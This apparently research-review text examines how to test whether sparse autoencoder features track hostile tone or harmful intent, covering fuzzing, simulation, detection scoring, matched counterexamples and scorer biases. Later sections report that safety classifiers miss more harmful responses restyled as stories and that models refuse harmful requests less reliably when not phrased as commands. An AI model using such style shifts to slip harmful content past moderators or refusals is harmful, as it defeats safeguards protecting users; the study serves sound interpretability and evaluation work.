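Each copy should have only one marked word. Every marked token has to fit the label, so marking "stupid", "ugly" and "damn" together would cause trouble if the feature was active on only two of them. Marking one word in each copy also prevents the number of marks from revealing the answer.

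Suppose the tester does this for the 46 harsh, harmful texts that activated the original feature, making 92 copies. The feature is active on the marked insult in 41 texts and on the marked harm word in 4. Of the 92 copies, 45 therefore have an active marked word and 47 an inactive one. Under the tone label, a perfect scorer accepts every copy with a marked insult and rejects the others:

fuzzing score of the tone label = ½ × (41/45 + 42/47) = ½ × (0.911 + 0.894) = 0.902

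The harm label scores 0.098. The two scores add up to 1 because the labels imply opposite answers for every copy. A score far below 0.50 therefore means the feature is active on the other kind of word, not that the scorer has failed. If the feature were active on both marked words in some texts and on neither in the rest, both labels would score 0.50.

Marking the same word in a distractor provides a further check. If the feature is active on "damn" in the harsh request to repair the bike, it doesn't need a harmful request to be active on that word. But the order of the sentences matters, because the language models in these studies process text from left to right, so activations on "damn" can't depend on anything that comes later. The requests to steal and repair the bike are identical up to "Help me", so the feature must have the same activation on "damn" in both.

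Because the model processes text from left to right, some texts must put the request before the insult to test whether harm changes the response to harsh words, as in "Help me steal my neighbour's bike tonight. The damn thing is in the hallway again." Left-to-right processing can also delay the response to harm. A harm feature might be active on "tonight" rather than "steal", because more of the request is available by then. If the feature is inactive on both marked words in many texts, the tester should check the next few tokens and use separate texts to settle on a marking rule.

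Fuzzing fails when no single word conveys the intent. *ToxiREX* (2026) describes two kinds of implicit toxicity. In one, people state something harmful or offensive without using toxic words. "Help me take it before he notices" is similar, because every word in it could appear in a harmless request. In the other, people say one thing and imply another, as in "It would be a shame if his brakes failed." A tester could mark the whole sentence, but the scorer would then be judging the complete text, as in detection.

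This problem is common in real posts. Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022), in *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions*, had three people highlight the toxic words in each of about 11,000 posts that earlier raters had called toxic. In about 5,000 of the posts, no two people highlighted the same word. One was a complaint about people from Portland moving to California and ruining the culture. Not all of these posts conveyed their toxicity indirectly, though, because raters often disagreed about whether a post was toxic at all. In a separate check of 87 posts, a majority of the five raters called only 51 toxic.

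Insults are much easier to mark than harmful intentions. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same project, reports that most highlighted passages were single words, with "stupid" and "idiot" among the most frequent. More than 6,000 of the 7,939 training posts contained insults. A tester can use such data to choose words for the tone copies, but it offers little for the harm copies.

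Word lists can do some of the tone marking if the tester filters them. In the 2021 competition, a list of words that were common inside the highlighted passages but not outside them scored an F1 of 65 percent, compared with 71 percent for the winning system. In the 2022 experiments, an unfiltered list of every word highlighted in the training data scored 41 percent, compared with 63 percent for the best model. Words that are toxic in one post may be harmless in another, so someone should still read each marked text.

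Indirect harm is hard to mark, so a fuzzing test will consist mainly of texts with explicit verbs such as "steal". Even if the harm label scores lower than the tone label on these texts, the feature might still respond to harm that is spread over a sentence. Fuzzing is therefore better evidence about which words activate a feature than about whether the feature represents intent.

### Adding distractors to simulation

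Paulo and colleagues note that simulation traditionally uses only activating text, even though a label should also predict when a feature is inactive. A small example, with invented strengths given in the table, shows how much this can matter. The feature is active on "scum" in the threat "Pay up scum!" but inactive throughout the harsh but harmless distractor "Such a stupid film".

| Token | True activation | Prediction from the tone label | Prediction from the harm label |
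|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| up | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| scum | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| ! | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Such | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stupid | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| film | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the threat alone, the tone label predicts 0, 0, 9, 0, exactly the true values, so the correlation is 1.00. The label also predicts 0, 0, 9, 0 for the distractor, where the true values are all zero. Over the eight tokens, the average activation is 1.125 and the average prediction is 2.25. The numerator of the correlation is 60.75 and the two sums of squares are 70.875 and 121.5:

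r = 60.75 / √(70.875 × 121.5) ≈ 0.65

The drop from 1.00 to 0.65 reveals a mistake that the threat could not reveal. More distractors of this kind would lower the score further, to 0.45 with three and 0.28 with nine. Scores are therefore comparable only if each label is scored on the same texts in the same proportions.

Even with the distractor, simulation gives the wrong label a higher score. The harm label correctly predicts that the feature is active on the threat and not on the film review, but it predicts activation across the whole threat. Its correlation is 22.5 / √(70.875 × 50) ≈ 0.38, well below the tone label's 0.65.

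This result follows from Chen's formula, which separates the variation within passages from the variation between them. The tone label predicts the same average strength for both passages, so its entire score comes from placing the activation on the right word in the threat. The harm label's entire score comes from distinguishing the two passages. Deciding between tone and harm depends on the variation between passages, so a tester should report that part of the score separately. A simpler method is to take the highest true activation and the highest prediction in each passage and correlate the two over many passages.

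Correlation also can't score a cell in which the feature is always inactive, because the true activations don't vary and the formula would divide by zero. For such a cell, the tester can report the average of the highest predictions. In the example, the tone label's highest prediction for the distractor is 9 and the harm label's is 0, the true value.

### Which score to use

Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score where possible, because each fails in different ways. Detection, with a separate result for each cell, gives the best evidence of whether harsh tone or harm makes a text activate the feature. The paired test on the distractors then shows whether one label's lead could be due to chance. This evidence is also the most relevant to a monitor that has to classify whole messages.

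The answer also depends on what the feature is supposed to represent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* requires a true reasoning feature to stay stable when only the tone changes. A harm feature should meet the same standard. The original feature doesn't, because the share of harmful requests that activate it falls from 92 to 12 percent when their tone becomes neutral.

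Fuzzing is a narrower test of whether a label matches the words the feature is active on, and it can disagree with detection without either being wrong. For example, a feature might be active on both polite and harsh threats, but specifically on the insult when a threat contains one. The harm label would then score higher on detection, and the tone label would score higher on fuzzing. "Harmful" would be the better label for a monitor, but someone studying how the model processes insults would also need to know which words the feature is active on.

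Simulation is most useful when the feature is active in several cells but at different strengths. In the earlier threshold example, the feature's typical highest activations were 9 on harsh harmful texts, 7 on harsh harmless ones, 1 on neutral harmful ones and 0 on neutral harmless ones. If any activation above zero counts, both labels get a detection score of 0.83, the same score they would get if either property were enough to activate the feature. But if each label predicts 8 for the texts it fits and 0 for the others, the correlation with the four activations is 0.98 for the tone label and 0.20 for the harm label.

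## What tests with matched counterexamples have found

No published study appears to have tested sparse autoencoder features on text that varies tone and harm independently. The closest studies either use harmful text without varying its tone or apply the same kind of test to other properties, such as days of the week and step-by-step reasoning.

### Toxicity and harm

Researchers often choose toxicity features in ways that don't separate tone from harm. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), which aims to make language models less toxic, selected features using a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms. The researchers took the five features that activated most strongly on the sequence and the ten that were active on the most tokens, then discarded those with irrelevant labels on Neuronpedia. A feature that responds only to harsh words could pass both steps, because every term in the sequence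 is harsh and "hostile language" would look like a relevant label.

For each language, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) selects features that are active much more often on toxic examples than on clean ones, then uses them to detect toxicity in held-out examples. This method can also select a feature that mainly follows tone. The feature from the earlier scoring example is active on 92 percent of harsh, harmful texts, 80 percent of harsh, harmless ones, 12 percent of neutral, harmful ones and 2 percent of neutral, harmless ones. If all of the toxic examples are harmful and 90 percent of them are harsh, while the clean examples are all harmless and only 1 percent of them are harsh, the feature would be active on 84 percent of the toxic examples and 3 percent of the clean ones. It would detect toxicity equally well in held-out examples with the same mix.

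Work on probes (classifiers trained on a model's activations) has controlled wording more carefully. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that in many publicly available safety datasets, the words alone reveal the correct answer. The researchers therefore built six datasets of minimal pairs, in which the two texts share every word except the ones that decide the answer. They also tracked words that kept appearing on only one side, such as "never", and put them on the other side in later pairs. A four-cell set needs the same balancing, but these pairs vary only whether a text is harmful, false or in breach of a rule, not its tone.

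*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained harmfulness probes on English prompts and tested them in other languages, using two open models. The probes did worse in languages with fewer resources when tested with hard negatives, which are harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones. This decline did not show up with easier harmless prompts. A feature that passes a tone and harm test in English may therefore need another test before anyone relies on it in a language such as Swahili.

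### Neuron labels on new sentences

An early test with purpose-written text looked at neurons rather than sparse autoencoder features. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* examined the labels that GPT-4 had written for GPT-2 XL in the project by Bills and colleagues. About 1,700 neurons had labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8, and the researchers picked 300 of them at random. For each neuron, they collected two sets of sentences:

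- **Sentences that fit the label.** GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covered and put each one in a sentence. The researchers then measured whether the neuron was active on it.
- **Sentences that activate the neuron.** The researchers searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered them.

The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95 percent valid, and removed the faulty or ambiguous ones. On average, the neurons were active on 64 percent of the sentences that fit their labels (precision), and the labels fit 50 percent of the sentences that activated the neurons (recall). The mean F1 was 0.56.

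The labels did contain some information, since labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00. But higher simulation scores didn't go with higher F1 scores. The correlation was −0.1, although a strong correlation would have been hard to find when every simulation score was between 0.8 and 1. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday and in one about Philadelphia, but not in one about Thursday.

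A label can get a perfect simulation score and still be wrong half the time. The researchers imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". The simulation score came from ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5 percent chance that any of the five random texts does, so the scoring would almost never expose the mistake. A test in which half of the sentences contain "2001" would expose it immediately. Similarly, the label "harmful" can score well on a feature that responds to tone, because random text contains so few polite threats.

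Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as their labels suggest. For example, they could give the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and replace the activation of a "years" neuron with its activation from a prompt about another year. If the model uses that neuron to represent the year, its answer should change to match. They found no evidence that the neurons had this causal role. Similarly, a feature can be active on every harmful text without affecting how the model responds.

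More recent work applies the same idea to sparse autoencoders. In *SAEExplainer*, texts about web development failed to activate a feature with that label, but texts written from a narrower label, the programming language Dart, activated it strongly. The original label had the right subject but was too broad.

A language model asked to write texts showing "intent to harm" will probably produce many harsh threats. These fit the label "hostile tone" equally well, so writing texts to fit a label doesn't by itself separate harm from tone.

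### Features that miss similar text

A feature can also have a good label and still be inactive on many texts that fit the label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens, without using the labels themselves. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activate it, ten with the strongest activations and five sampled across the activation range, favoring stronger ones. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten similar texts based on these. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

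The prompt for writing new texts didn't include the labels because, if a text written from a label doesn't activate the feature, it is unclear whether the label is wrong or the feature is unreliable. In preliminary experiments, adding automated labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

Their main experiment used an autoencoder with about one million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Chance explains little of this, even with only ten texts per feature. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.85, only about 13 of the 1,347 would score 0.5 or less by chance, and practically none would score 0.2 or less.

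The generated texts could have been poor imitations, so human raters compared them with real activating texts without knowing which were which. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature, the raters judged 79 percent indistinguishable from the feature's activating texts and only one unrelated. They judged 83 percent of real activating texts indistinguishable.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, at between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million features, compared with between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with 65,000. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, stays inactive because a more specific one, such as one for algebra, is active instead. A harm feature might miss a phishing email this way if the autoencoder also had a feature for scams.

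These figures probably understate the problem for unusual features. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 activating texts in two million tokens, and features that often became inactive when the texts were shortened. These filters removed 79 percent of features in the million-feature autoencoders. A feature for harmful intent might depend on several sentences of context, so the filters could easily have removed it.

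Sensitivity cannot be used to choose between a tone label and a harm label, because the new texts imitate both the tone and the content of the old ones. But it does provide a baseline. If a feature is active on only half of new harsh threats and about half of polite threats, its inactivity on the other polite threats is not evidence that it depends on tone.

### How "reasoning" features failed

The closest parallel to a tone and harm test concerns reasoning. In January 2026, Ma, Liang and colleagues asked whether features that appear to detect reasoning actually respond to the phrases that usually accompany it. They started with 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 passages of ordinary web text, each up to 64 tokens long, and recorded every feature's highest activation in each passage. A feature became a candidate if it met three criteria:

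- Its average activation was higher on reasoning by at least 0.3 standard deviations. This measure is called Cohen's d.
- The difference was statistically significant at the 1 percent level, after a correction for testing many features.
- Its AUC for telling reasoning from web text was at least 0.6.

The researchers kept the 100 candidates with the highest d for each combination of model, layer and reasoning collection. The 14 main combinations used two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. One collection contained difficult mathematics problems and the other general questions.

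They then added a few words to web text that contained no reasoning. For each candidate, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly on average and inserted three of the top ten into each passage. They also tried inserting common two-word and three-word sequences, eight methods in all, and kept whichever had the largest effect. Each comparison used 500 passages with the added words and 500 without. The table shows how many of each 100 candidates fell into each category.

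| Effect of the added words | Increase in activation (Cohen's d) | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.8 or more | 44 | 23–66 |
| Moderate | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12 | 6–16 |
| Weak | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18 | 14–25 |
| None or too small to count | Below 0.2, or not significant | 26 | 10–55 |

Between 45 and 90 percent of the candidates therefore responded to the added words. With other models and other ways of ranking the candidates, the share ranged from 43 to 96 percent. Keeping the best of eight methods favours a positive result, but with samples of this size, chance alone would produce an effect of 0.2 in fewer than 1 percent of features.

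The range includes many small effects. In two older Gemma 2 models, at most 8 percent of candidates responded strongly. Even where the mean activation rose to about the level of real reasoning, activation in the typical passage sometimes stayed lower. In one layer of the larger Gemma 3 model, the added words raised the mean from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning, but raised the median only from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 for reasoning. A few words activated these features strongly in some passages but not in all.

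Candidates that hadn't responded to added words went through a second test, up to 20 from each combination. Gemini 3 Pro read a feature's most activating passages, proposed a pattern that might explain them, and wrote two kinds of counterexample. False positives had the proposed pattern but contained no reasoning. False negatives kept the reasoning of an activating passage but changed its vocabulary, sentence structure or style.

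A false positive counted only if its activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on the original reasoning passages. A false negative counted only if its activation was below a tenth of that threshold, which is 5 percent of the maximum. For a feature with a maximum of 20, a false positive had to exceed 10 and a false negative had to stay below 1. Anything in between counted as neither, which excluded borderline cases.

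Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three valid counterexamples of each kind. It then classified the feature using all of the evidence. It classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for roughly 95 percent of them. It needed only one or two rounds for most of the features where the researchers recorded the number.

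One feature was most active on arithmetic in the first person, including a plan for sharing 17 sweets between two children. It was also active on first-person plans for assembling a bookshelf, checking a car's tyres and setting an alarm clock. When Gemini rewrote the sweets problem without "I", the feature was no longer active. The feature seems to respond to someone narrating their next steps.

Some of the false positives are open to dispute. For example, checking the recommended pressure to work out which tyre looks low is arguably simple practical reasoning. The false negatives are stronger evidence, because they keep a calculation that is clearly reasoning. But at least one is not a close paraphrase, because it describes shortcuts for multiplying large numbers without working through any multiplication.

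### Why sparsity can favour a surface cue

Ma, Liang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for features to follow wording. They divide the activations for a reasoning passage into a cue that is always the same, such as the word "wait", and a part that varies with what the passage is about:

h = c·v₁ + s·g

Here h is the list of activations, v₁ is the cue's direction and c is the cue's strength. The variable part, g, is random and spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions, all at right angles to v₁ and to each other, and s sets its overall size. Its typical strength in each of these directions is s/√(k − 1), which shrinks as k grows.

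The autoencoder describes h by giving each direction a strength zᵢ. It chooses the strengths that minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on their total size:

‖h − Wz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₖ|)

W contains the k directions, and λ controls the size of the penalty. Because the directions are at right angles, the problem splits into a separate one for each direction. The best solution shrinks each strength by λ/2, or sets it to zero if it was smaller than that.

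The cue loses λ/2 only once because all its strength is in one direction, while the variable part loses up to λ/2 in every direction. If the variable part's strengths are small, most of them disappear. The table shows the share of the variable part's average squared length that remains when c and s are both 1 and λ is 0.5, calculated from the exact expression in the researchers' proof.

| Directions in the variable part | Typical strength in each | Share of variable part kept | Share of cue kept |
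|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 42% | 56% |
| 25 | 0.20 | 8% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.2% | 56% |

The theorem states this as an upper limit. If u = λ√(k − 1)/(2s), the average squared length that survives is at most

s² × √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u

The limit falls very quickly as u rises. A second theorem covers autoencoders that keep only the K strongest units and set the rest to zero. They keep at most a share K/(k − 1) × [2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2] of the variable part. With 10 units and 10,000 directions, that limit is about 2 percent. They preserve the cue in full as long as it is among the 10 strongest.

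The assumptions are highly idealised. The autoencoder already has exactly the right directions and always finds the best strengths for them, whereas a real one has to learn both, and its directions overlap. The variable part is also assumed to be completely random, but real reasoning may have parts that recur from one passage to the next, such as a direction for abandoning a failed plan. A recurring part would be as easy to represent as the word "wait", and nothing in the theorem implies that the autoencoder would drop it. The researchers say the analysis is not a full account of how autoencoders learn.

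### Can such a search clear a feature?

A feature could in principle pass this search. If Gemini wrote 50 texts of each kind and none was a valid counterexample, the feature would probably fail on fewer than 6 percent of such texts. But none of the 248 features passed, so the results include no example of a pass. A feature that the researchers knew to be genuine would have been a useful control.

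The stopping rule also gives almost the same result for an imperfect feature as for a useless one. Suppose a feature gives the wrong response to 10 percent of the texts of each kind, independently. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least three false positives is 89 percent, and the chance of at least three false negatives is the same, so the search would find three of each about 79 percent of the time. A four-cell set with 50 texts per cell would show about 45 correct responses in each cell, and most people would call that a good feature.

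A mixed feature would do worse still. One feature in the earlier scoring examples was active on 92 percent of harsh, harmful texts, 30 percent of harsh, harmless ones and 2 percent of neutral, harmful ones. If its activations were strong enough to count, a search would quickly find three harsh, harmless reviews that activated it and three polite threats that didn't. Classifying it as a tone feature on that basis would ignore that it was about three times as likely to be active on a harsh text if the text was also harmful. Ma, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out features that combine wording with reasoning, or reasoning spread across many features.

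A fairer test is to choose the feature and its threshold in advance, then report how often they classify passages correctly. *Beyond Token Scale* did this in September 2026 for five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking (abandoning one approach and trying another). The researchers used one set of passages to select a feature for each kind and another to confirm the choice. They then tested each feature on passages rewritten to keep the reasoning without telltale words such as "wait", and on passages rewritten to keep those words without the reasoning.

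Two ordinary autoencoders, which process each token separately, detected less than 5 percent of the backtracking passages once the telltale words were removed. A new design, which averages the activations over a span of text before the autoencoder processes them, detected 66 percent and mostly did not respond to passages that had only the words. The autoencoders used the same model and training text, so the difference probably comes from the design. In a 100-token span, one token contributes only a hundredth of the average, while a property of the whole passage can affect every token.

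The new design still missed a third of the backtracking passages, and backtracking is only one of the five kinds. But the result shows that a feature can do well on matched counterexamples, and it suggests that the failures Ma, Liang and colleagues found may come partly from how ordinary autoencoders process text. Like backtracking, tone and harm usually belong to whole passages, so a tester who finds only word features might try an autoencoder that works on longer spans.

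### From reasoning to tone and harm

The same design applies directly to tone-matched examples. A text with the style of reasoning but none of the substance corresponds to a savage but harmless review, and reasoning in a different style corresponds to a polite threat. Inserting hostile words into neutral text is also a quick check to run before building a four-cell set. If putting "stupid" into a lentil recipe activates a feature as strongly as a real threat does, the feature probably responds to that word, and neither "hostile tone" nor "intent to harm" would be the right label.

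Ma, Liang and colleagues chose candidate reasoning features by comparing two collections that differed in many ways besides reasoning. When they switched from one reasoning collection to another, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features stayed the same. Features that tracked reasoning in general should have overlapped more. Toxic and clean texts also differ in vocabulary, topic and source, so a tester who selects toxicity features by comparing them should repeat the selection on a second dataset.

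The 45 to 90 percent range describes features with the largest differences between reasoning and web text, in particular layers of particular models, so it isn't an estimate of how many features with "harm" in their labels really respond to tone.

The theorem doesn't predict which label will do better either. It gives more reason to expect features for properties that stay the same from text to text, but harsh tone can be sarcasm, insults or impatience, and harm can be theft, fraud or violence. Individual words such as "stupid" and "steal" vary less than either, so the theorem gives more reason to expect word features than tone features.

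Harm might be an exception. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* cites a 2025 finding that models represent harmfulness and refusing a request in separate directions. If the harmfulness direction is the same for theft, fraud and violence, an autoencoder could represent harm as efficiently as a single word. Smith and colleagues' results are mixed, since their classifiers detected harmful requests almost perfectly but single autoencoder features did not. The model may have a usable representation of harm that the autoencoder divides among many features. If so, the best label for any one of them could be narrower than both "hostile tone" and "intent to harm".

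## How the test can mislead, and the checks that show it

Even a carefully built four-cell set can give the wrong answer about a feature. For example, the scorer may misjudge the texts, or a rewrite may have changed more than the tone. A tester can detect most of these faults from numbers that are easy to collect, and can detect some before measuring any feature.

### Scorers that confuse tone with harm

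A scorer applying the harm label has to judge whether each text is harmful, and language models' judgements of harm depend partly on how a text sounds. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, gave eleven models news-site comments that people had judged non-toxic. Every model wrongly flagged comments with offensive terms more often than comments without them. But about half of GPT-4o's false alarms were on comments with no offensive terms, and GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled "Yes you are." toxic.

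Larger models made fewer of these mistakes, but newer models still make them. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,030 memes separately for incivility (a rude or dismissive tone) and intolerance (such as prejudice, stereotyping or violent threats). GPT-5.1 matched the human labels on 74 percent of memes for tone and 81 percent for content. It missed 16 percent of the intolerant memes and wrongly flagged 21 percent of the others as intolerant. Judging memes also requires understanding an image, so GPT-5.1's accuracy on plain text may differ. But if a scorer judges tone less accurately than harm, a correct tone label will be at a disadvantage.

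A change of style can also make a model miss harmful text. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four models that specialise in detecting such text. They had a language model rewrite 100 chatbot responses, half of them harmful, in other styles. People's judgements of harm hardly changed, but three of the four models missed more of the harmful responses when they read like stories.

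| Model | Harmful responses missed, original style | Harmful responses missed, story style |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

Each percentage comes from only 50 responses, so WildGuard's increase is five responses. A formal news style, which is closer to the tone of a polite scam, doubled the HarmBench classifier's misses to 24 percent but barely affected the other three.

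The opposite mistake is common with slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed and use with pride or affection. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models on 300 posts containing slurs, which members of the targeted communities had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. The models agreed poorly with these labels (Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30). WildGuard, which is designed for chatbot conversations rather than social media posts, flagged every reclaimed use. A tester who uses it to screen harsh but harmless texts could still wrongly discard many of them.

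A more detailed harm label won't necessarily help. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 improved but Llama 3 and WildChat got worse. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mainly because it became more lenient towards both reclaimed and derogatory posts.

### Checking the scorer before measuring the feature

In detection, the scorer's answers depend only on the label and the text, so a tester can run the scorer on the whole four-cell set before measuring any feature. The tester can then compare the answers with people's ratings of tone and harm, and reuse them for every feature tested with those labels.

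Suppose a feature is active on all 100 harmful texts in a set of 200 and on none of the harmless ones, so the harm label is exactly right. The scorer recognises only 70 percent of the neutral, harmful texts but makes no other mistakes. It is then right about 50 + 35 = 85 of the 100 active texts and all 100 inactive ones:

balanced accuracy of the harm label = ½ × (0.85 + 1.00) = 0.925

The score should have been 1.00, and either the scorer or the feature could be at fault. Even a perfect scorer would give almost the same score, 0.935, if the feature were inactive on 30 percent of the neutral, harmful texts. The tester can find out which is at fault by recalculating the score from the human ratings. The result will be 1.00 if the scorer was the problem and 0.935 if the feature was.

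The scorer may also mistake harshness for harm. Let p be the share of neutral, harmful texts that it correctly calls harmful, and f the share of harsh, harmless texts that it wrongly calls harmful. If the cells are equal in size and the scorer makes no mistakes in the other two, the harm label scores:

- 0.75 + (p − f)/4 on a feature that responds only to harm
- 0.75 − (p − f)/4 on a feature that responds only to tone

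| p | f | Harm label's score on a harm feature | Harm label's score on a tone feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.925 | 0.575 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.825 | 0.675 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.825 |

When p and f are equal, the harm label scores the same on both features, so the test is uninformative. When f is larger than p, the harm label scores higher on the feature it doesn't describe. If p − f is small, the tester should change the scorer or rely on the human ratings.

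This check works only if the ratings separate tone from harm. The toxicity scale in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) does not, because its second step is "mildly negative or dismissive tone". A scorer that confused tone with harm would look accurate on that scale. The instructions in *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) are a better model for rating tone. They tell GPT-4.1 to rate politicians' tweets from 0 to 3 by the author's posture alone, regardless of whether the claim is true.

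The wording of the scorer's prompt can also affect the scores. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) varied how politely the prompt addressed eight models that were rating the relevance of search results. Most models' ratings changed little, but one model's changed a lot, mainly in strictness. A more lenient scorer might accept more texts of every kind, raising both p and f, so the tester should use the same prompt for both labels and for the check. Politeness affected the ranking of results less than the ratings, so a tester who asks for ratings instead of yes or no answers can calculate the AUC, which depends only on ranking, as a second measure.

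### Rewrites that change more than tone

Suppose a feature is active on 46 of 50 harsh threats but on only 20 after a language model rewrites them in a neutral tone. The change in tone may explain the drop of 52 percentage points, but so may other changes the rewriting model could have made, such as correcting spelling, changing the length or weakening the threat.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, ran into this problem when they studied reward models, which score chatbot responses. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors, whatever they had asked it to change. Their solution is to rewrite each text twice and compare the two rewrites. For the threats, the model would make each text neutral and then make the neutral version harsh again:

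effect of tone = share active after both rewrites − share active after the first

If the feature is active on 30 of the 50 texts after both rewrites, the effect of tone is (30 − 20)/50, or 20 percentage points. The other 32 points come from something the second rewrite did not restore, such as the spelling mistakes.

The method assumes that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This is doubtful for tone, because polite wording is often longer than blunt wording, so both comparisons would include a difference in length. The method also assumes that the effects of the accidental changes add to the effect of tone. This may not hold for a feature that stays at zero until its input is strong enough.

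The tester should therefore check length directly. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes a system that rewrites emotional text in milder terms, keeps each rewrite within 20 percent of the original length, and checks for contradictions. For a 16-word request, that allows 13 to 19 words. But a rewrite can drop a threat without contradicting the original, so people also need to rate the harm again after rewriting.

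A softer tone can come with other changes, such as an added apology. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse unsafe requests, so a scorer may associate apologies with safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested surface cues including apologies, citations and length, and concluded that language models' safety judgments are not robust to them.

Changing tone can also change grammar, for example when a harsh command becomes a polite question. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful requests into eight grammatical forms, or moods. All 16 models they tested refused less reliably when a request was not a command. In the models whose activations they examined, a simple classifier still separated harmful from harmless requests with about 70 percent accuracy in every form. The models' internal representation of harm therefore changed much less than their behaviour.

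Klerings and colleagues traced part of the effect in Gemma 2 2B to a sparse autoencoder feature whose label describes commands. Amplifying this feature made the model refuse every harmful request it had previously answered, while amplifying random features made it refuse an average of 18 percent. Amplifying the command feature also made the model refuse about half of the previously answered harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Someone who chose this feature for its effect on refusal could reasonably have labeled it "harmful requests." It would also look like a tone feature in a four-cell set where the harsh texts were commands and the neutral ones were questions.

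To rule this out, every cell needs the same mix of commands, questions and statements. The five bicycle texts meet this requirement because each has one statement followed by a command that begins "Help me".

### Generated text and short passages

Even a faithful rewrite may be unlike the text that normally activates a feature. This shows up in the harsh, harmful cell, where the feature should be most active. If it is active on 45 of 50 natural texts there but only 25 of 50 generated ones, its inactivity on generated polite threats is weak evidence that it needs a harsh tone. The tester should report results for natural and generated texts separately in every cell, and rely on the natural ones when the two disagree.

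Natural passages can be too short to show what the writer intends. "I'll be waiting by her car at six" could be a threat or an offer of a lift. In the pipeline that Paulo and colleagues describe, the model reads up to 256 tokens but the explainer receives passages of only 32, so a feature can be active because of a threat the explainer never sees. They expected their pipeline to describe such long-range features poorly and left them for later work. They found that passage length made little difference to typical scores, but they also thought 32 tokens were enough for most features. A few harm features could score badly without affecting the typical score.

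Short passages can even make the wrong label score higher than the right one. Suppose a feature responds to harmful intent, and a tester scores it on 100 activating passages and 100 mild, harmless ones. The table shows what a perfect scorer would find if the harsh words tended to be closer to the active token than the evidence of intent was.

| Passage length | Active passages that show harm | Active passages that show harsh tone | Harm label's score | Tone label's score |
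|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 60 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 256 tokens | 100 | 90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

To check whether short passages leave out the intent, the tester can score the same passages at several lengths. If the harm label improves much more than the tone label as the passages get longer, the short ones lacked the text needed to see the intent. The tester can also run the model on the short passage alone. If the feature is no longer active, it depended on text that the scorer didn't have.

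Extra context helps models recognise harm, though the gain may be small. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, adding background written by a language model improved detection of implicit hate in tweets by up to 3 F1 points. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) treats context-dependent hate as a separate category because no single method suits every kind of implicit hate. A tester should leave context-dependent texts out of the harmful cells unless they include the context that makes them harmful.

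### Degrees of harshness and mixed features

Sorting texts into "harsh" and "neutral" hides differences in harshness within each group. In the earlier scoring example, the original feature was active on 92 percent of harsh, harmful texts and 80 percent of harsh, harmless ones. A difference in harshness between these two sets of texts could explain that gap by itself.

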